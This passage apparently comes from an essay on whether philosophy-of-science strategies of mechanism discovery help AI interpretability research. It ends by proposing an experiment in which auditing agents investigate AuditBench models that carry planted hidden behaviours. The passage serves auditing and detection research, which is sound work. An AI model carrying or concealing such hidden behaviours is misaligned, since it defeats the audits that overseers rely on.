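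However, interpretability researchers already use much of what Darden describes without having learned it from her. Wang and colleagues reasoned backward from GPT-2's output to the heads that choose a name, and when their ablation failed, they looked for the reason instead of giving up the hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded on their own that generating hypotheses is the hard part of an audit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a science of conjecture and refutation, a view researchers could have learned from almost any introduction to scientific method.

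Williams and colleagues accept that researchers can do philosophy themselves, but think that doing it well takes training and that people who don't know the literature risk reinventing it. They add that most papers in the field still don't draw on philosophy. This is a fair reply as far as concepts are concerned. Without Long, researchers might have taken much longer to notice the flaw in the introspection studies.

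The reply is weaker for strategies of discovery. In the examples Williams and colleagues give, philosophers mostly clarified what researchers should look for or what would count as finding it, but did not supply a strategy that led someone to a mechanism she would otherwise have missed. Darden and Craver's strategies might inspire new methods, but this is still only a suggestion. The fact that researchers already reason in similar ways may mean that the strategies are sound, or that writing them down adds nothing.

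Researchers could test this with auditing agents by giving one group the seven steps and another group equally long instructions that only encourage thoroughness. Both groups would investigate the AuditBench models and some models with no planted behaviour. If each group investigated each of the 56 AuditBench models 16 times, it would complete 896 runs. At success rates near 35%, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than two or three percentage points, so an improvement of five or more would be noticeable. Fourteen behaviours are too few to show that the improvement would carry over to other goals. The experiment would test steps 4 to 6 only if the agents had to name the internal part responsible as well as the behaviour.
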